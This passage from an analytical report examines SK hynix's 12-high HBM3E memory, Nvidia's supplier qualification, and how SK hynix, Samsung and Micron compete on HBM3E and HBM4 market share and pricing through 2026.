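The second quarter of 2025 is the most useful for judging output. SK hynix's DRAM shipments rose by about 25% while prices barely moved, in the same quarter that the 12-high stack was due to become the larger part of HBM3E sales. This is consistent with a successful increase in 12-high production, although ordinary DRAM could account for much of the growth.

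After that, revenue grew mostly because prices rose. Based on compounded quarterly changes, SK hynix sold roughly 40% more DRAM in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, at a little over twice the average price. Its DRAM revenue in won grew 2.9-fold over the same period, which agrees well with those rough figures.

By October 2026, SK hynix's profits were an even poorer guide to its HBM yield. The company reported third-quarter revenue of 104.6 trillion won and an operating margin of 80% (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Chief financial officer Kim Woo-hyun said the HBM prices agreed for the following year, which reflected the higher value of HBM4, would narrow the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*). If higher HBM prices narrow the gap, ordinary DRAM must have been the more profitable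 of the two, so a company-wide margin of 80% could coexist with a wide range of HBM3E yields.

In its October 2026 results, SK hynix expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in both shipments and revenue in the fourth quarter. HBM3E must therefore still have led on at least one of those measures in the third quarter, two years after the 12-high stack entered mass production. HBM4 had taken a while to reach large volumes. SK hynix said in October 2025 that HBM4 was already in mass production, but according to the AI-assisted translation of the call published by 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, Kim said a year later that mass production and shipments had begun in earnest only in the third quarter of 2026.

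SK hynix gave no number for HBM3E shipments and didn't say whether they would fall. It was adding HBM4 capacity at M15X, a new plant in Cheongju that it expected to run at full capacity by the end of the year. It also forecast that its total DRAM shipments would rise by around 25% in the fourth quarter. HBM4 could therefore overtake HBM3E even if SK hynix didn't cut HBM3E production.

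## How did the stack reach Nvidia, and was SK hynix the only supplier?

SK hynix was probably the first company to supply Nvidia with 12-high HBM3E, but not the only one. Micron's 36 GB stack is also in Blackwell Ultra, and in October 2025 Nvidia named Samsung as an HBM3E supplier.

### What Nvidia's qualification involves

Nvidia tests a memory part itself before it buys the part in volume, a process called qualification. It doesn't publish the criteria or the results. Suppliers rarely comment either, so most of what is known comes from Korean press reports about Samsung, which had the most trouble passing. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Stumbles Again on NVIDIA’s 12-Hi HBM3E Validation* (2025) and TrendForce's *Samsung 12H HBM3e Reportedly Clears NVIDIA Tests After 18-Month Setback* (2025) summarize that coverage, which suggests roughly these steps:

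1. The memory maker runs its own acceptance tests. An industry insider told the Korean outlet Aju News that these are like a mock exam using the same paper as Nvidia's real one.
2. The maker sends samples to Nvidia.
3. Nvidia certifies the bare die.
4. Nvidia verifies the full package.

A stack can fail Nvidia's qualification even if its bare dies pass. Samsung's 12-high stack reportedly passed the bare-die stage in May 2025, then failed in June. Passing every stage doesn't guarantee an order either, because Nvidia and the supplier still have to agree on volume and price.

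Approval may also come in stages. TrendForce (2025) expected that Nvidia might extend a second phase of HBM4 certification after the initial approvals, to give slower suppliers time to adjust. So even an accurate report that a part has "passed" doesn't necessarily mean Nvidia is ready to buy it in volume.

### SK hynix's route to the GB300

At its press conference in May 2024, SK hynix said it planned to send out samples of the 12-high stack that month and start mass production in the third quarter. It began mass production a few days before the quarter ended.

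SK hynix (2025) claimed to be the first to supply the stack but didn't name a customer. KED Global (2025) called SK hynix the first company in the world to supply it to Nvidia. In March 2025, SK hynix exhibited the stack at GTC, Nvidia's annual conference, where Nvidia presented the GB300. Khan (2025) described the stack as the memory that powers the GB300.

Neither SK hynix nor Nvidia appears to have published the date the stack qualified. The start of mass production doesn't establish it, because a manufacturer can begin at its own risk before final approval. Sales rose sharply in the first quarter of 2025, so Nvidia had probably approved the stack by then.

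### The exclusivity report

On 18 March 2025, the Korean outlet Business Post reported that SK hynix would be the only supplier of 12-high HBM3E for Blackwell Ultra. It added that Micron had failed to win initial orders from Nvidia, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Locks in Exclusive 12H HBM3E Deal for NVIDIA’s GB300* (2025). The same day, Micron (2025) announced that its own 36 GB, 12-high stack was "designed into" Nvidia's B300 and GB300 systems.

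Both could be true, because "designed in" means that the customer has planned for the part in its product, regardless of how many it has ordered, if any. Two days later, Micron said in its *Fiscal Q2 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) that it had begun volume production of the 12-high stack and was working on capacity and yield. SK hynix had been mass-producing its version for almost six months, so it could plausibly have won all the first orders.

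The report was wrong, though, about Blackwell Ultra over its whole life. TechInsights took apart a Micron stack from an ordinary B300 server made by ASRock. The teardown is better evidence than any press report because it doesn't depend on what a supplier or an unnamed source chose to disclose. One stack can't show when Micron's deliveries began or how large they were. It came from a B300, not a GB300, but both use the same GPU and Micron had named both.

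Micron's own figures suggest a quick ramp. The table combines the March remarks with Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) and *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025).

| Date of remarks | HBM revenue in the latest quarter | Progress of HBM3E | HBM customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Over $1 billion | 12-high volume production has begun | 3 large ones |
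| June 2025 | Nearly 50% more | 12-high shipments due to overtake 8-high next quarter | 4 at high volume |
| September 2025 | Nearly $2 billion | Prices agreed for most of the 2026 supply | 6 in total |

These figures cover all of Micron's HBM customers, including AMD, which uses the same 36 GB stack in its MI355X accelerator, so they don't show how much went to Nvidia. But Micron had sold its whole HBM output for 2025 by March, and it expected the 12-high version to make up the vast majority of shipments in the second half of the year, when Blackwell Ultra was due to launch.

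Business Post also put Micron's HBM3E yield at around 75% for the 8-high stack and 70% for the 12-high in June 2025, according to TrendForce. If each layer failed independently, a 75% yield at eight layers would mean 65% at twelve. The reported 70% is higher, which fits a process in which some faults ruin a stack whatever its height, but these figures are unofficial.

SK hynix was very likely the largest supplier of the 12-high version, but its exact share isn't public. In September 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Passes NVIDIA HBM3E Quality Certification... Supply Resumes After 19 Months* put SK hynix's share of Nvidia's HBM3E at 75%. That figure also includes 8-high stacks, and the article gives no source for it.

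### Samsung's late approval

Samsung developed its 12-high HBM3E in February 2024, seven months before SK hynix began mass production. In October 2024, Samsung said its 8-high and 12-high versions were both in mass production and had completed important stages of quality testing with key customers. The Asia Business Daily reported that observers took this as a hint about Nvidia. Samsung sold HBM3E to AMD and Broadcom, but it didn't get Nvidia's approval.

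In January 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he expected Samsung's HBM3E to succeed, though it needed a new design. In March he said Nvidia looked forward to Samsung's participation in Blackwell Ultra, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang* (2025). Alpha Economy, a Korean outlet, expected approval by early June. But Business Post, citing securities analysts, reported that Samsung had failed to win approval for a third time and would try again in September.

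Samsung's main problem was heat, according to the Korean Economic Daily. Jun Young-hyun, head of Samsung's semiconductor division since May 2024, met Nvidia's leadership in early 2025 and then told his engineers to rework the DRAM die. Samsung was using its 1a process, a generation older than the 1b process its rivals used for HBM3E. Samsung's method of joining the dies, TC-NCF, can't be the whole explanation, because Micron was also using it when TrendForce compared the makers in 2024, and Micron's stack got into the B300.

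In September 2025 several Korean outlets reported that Samsung had finally passed. But Aju News reported that Samsung had only finished a second round of its own wafer tests, with results due within days, and still lacked Nvidia's formal approval. Samsung told The Asia Business Daily that it couldn't confirm anything about customers.

Reports of a first order were also inconsistent. In August the outlet AlphaBiz put the order at 30,000 to 50,000 units, according to Shaik (2025), in *Nvidia might have finally approved Samsung's 12-layer HBM3E chips*. By September AlphaBiz's figure was 10,000, according to SamMobile (2025). In October the outlet News1 reported only that Nvidia intended to buy the stack.

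The 10,000-unit order is unconfirmed and would have been very small. If a unit is one stack, the order would supply 1,250 GPUs, enough for 17 of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. Even 50,000 stacks would supply only about 87 racks.

Firmer evidence came at the end of October. Samsung (2025) said in its quarterly results that it was selling HBM3E "to all related customers", without naming them. The next day, in a statement about a joint factory project, NVIDIA (2025) referred to "a key supply collaboration for HBM3E and HBM4 today" with Samsung. In its own release on the project, Samsung mentioned working with Nvidia on HBM4 but not HBM3E.

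Nvidia's statement confirms that Samsung was supplying it with HBM3E, but neither company specified the stack height. Based on both this statement and the September reports, Samsung was probably supplying 12-high stacks for Blackwell Ultra, although Nvidia could have been buying 8-high stacks for other products.

### Market shares and prices

The market research firm Counterpoint compiles each maker's share of HBM revenue across all generations, stack heights and customers, so its figures don't measure shares of Nvidia's purchases or of the 12-high stack. The figures below come from Borecraft's *The HBM4E sampling race obscures who actually holds Rubin* (2026), 박's *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (2026) and Jie's *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (2026).

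| Quarter | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 64% | 15% | About 21% (the remainder) |
| Q3 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| Q1 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Q2 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |

For the third quarter of 2025, 박 puts Samsung's share at 23% instead of 22%, perhaps because Counterpoint revised its estimate. Both figures are well below the 40% that Wccftech reported for a year earlier.

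In September 2025, Micron forecast that its HBM share would match its share of the whole DRAM market that quarter. *SK Hynix’ Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM*, by LaPedus, reports that Counterpoint put Micron at 26% of DRAM but only 21% of HBM. Micron may have been measuring share differently, since its earlier remarks referred to "supply share", which could mean memory capacity shipped and not revenue.

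Reliable HBM3E prices are much harder to find because makers and customers set them in private contracts. Micron said it had agreed on prices for most of its 2026 supply but did not disclose them.

### Did the lead carry over to HBM4?

SK hynix began the next generation, HBM4, with a lead. It shipped what it called the world's first 12-high HBM4 samples in March 2025, and that September TrendForce expected it to remain Nvidia's dominant supplier in 2026.

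But Nvidia wanted faster memory for Rubin than the HBM4 standard of 8 Gbps per pin. It asked for 10 Gbps and later about 11. This suited Samsung, which had made the riskier choice to build its HBM4 with a newer generation of DRAM, called 1c, and a 4-nanometre base die. SK hynix and Micron kept the 1b DRAM they had used for HBM3E. Samsung's HBM4 runs at 11.7 Gbps, according to 박, and it announced its first commercial shipment on 12 February 2026. That month, TrendForce (2026) put Samsung ahead in Nvidia's validation and expected all three makers to become suppliers.

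In June, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that SK hynix's qualification was running late because of synchronization problems in the memory's interface, and that mass production had slipped to the third quarter. TrendForce changed its forecasts for HBM4 shipments in 2026 accordingly, as set out in TrendForce's *Memory Giants Split on HBM4 Strategy* (2026):

- SK hynix: from 4.5 billion gigabits to 4 billion
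- Samsung: from 3.5 billion gigabits to 4 billion

A 36 GB stack holds 288 gigabits, so SK hynix's cut equals about 1.7 million stacks, enough for roughly 217,000 Rubin GPUs. The cut also eliminated SK hynix's forecast lead over Samsung in HBM4.

According to Digital Today, SK hynix disputed that it was late, saying on an earnings call that HBM4 was on the schedule agreed with its customer. This doesn't necessarily contradict TrendForce, because the schedule had moved. TrendForce (2026) reported that Nvidia had revised Rubin's production plan by January 2026 and ordered more HBM3E for the B300 and GB300 in the meantime.

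SK hynix also had less reason to hurry. The Korean outlet Chosun Biz reported that the company was slowing the conversion of some HBM3E production lines to HBM4 and giving priority to ordinary DRAM, which had better margins. The technical trouble, Rubin's delay and the better margins on ordinary DRAM could all have contributed, but the public evidence doesn't show how much each mattered.

Nvidia tied itself more closely to SK hynix during the same months, through a multi-year partnership to develop and supply memory that SK hynix (2026) announced on 8 June. By then all three makers had approval to supply HBM4 for Rubin, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix to Supply Memory for NVIDIA Vera CPU as Partnership Deepens* (2026). Wang's *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp* (2026), citing the Korean outlet The Bell, reports that SK hynix began mass-production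 shipments of 12-high HBM4 to Nvidia at the end of June.

In July SK hynix's parent group and Nvidia signed letters of intent for a wider programme worth more than $500 billion. That sum also covers data centres, so it isn't the value of a memory order. NVIDIA (2026) said the agreement would secure a stable supply of next-generation memory, including HBM. Neither announcement included HBM volumes or a promise of exclusivity for SK hynix.

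Estimates of SK hynix's share of HBM4 vary widely. In its coverage of the June partnership, The Next Web cited analysts who put SK hynix's share of the HBM4 for Rubin at 60 to 70% and Samsung's at 25 to 30%. Those figures are hard to reconcile with TrendForce's forecast of equal shipments from the two companies, unless Samsung sells more than half of its HBM4 to other customers.

By October 2026, the investment bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung had overtaken SK hynix in total HBM revenue, with $8.7 billion in the third quarter to SK hynix's $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Bernstein based this estimate on export statistics for the Korean regions where each company makes HBM.

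The result depends heavily on that method. Bernstein estimated that from the second quarter to the third, Samsung's revenue grew by 33% and SK hynix's by 11%. This implies that they were almost level in the second quarter, with Samsung at about $6.5 billion and SK hynix at about $6.8 billion. Counterpoint's shares for the second quarter give SK hynix about 50% more revenue than Samsung. Applying Bernstein's growth rates to those shares still puts SK hynix about 25% ahead in the third quarter. Both firms' figures show Samsung catching up, but they differ on whether it has moved ahead.
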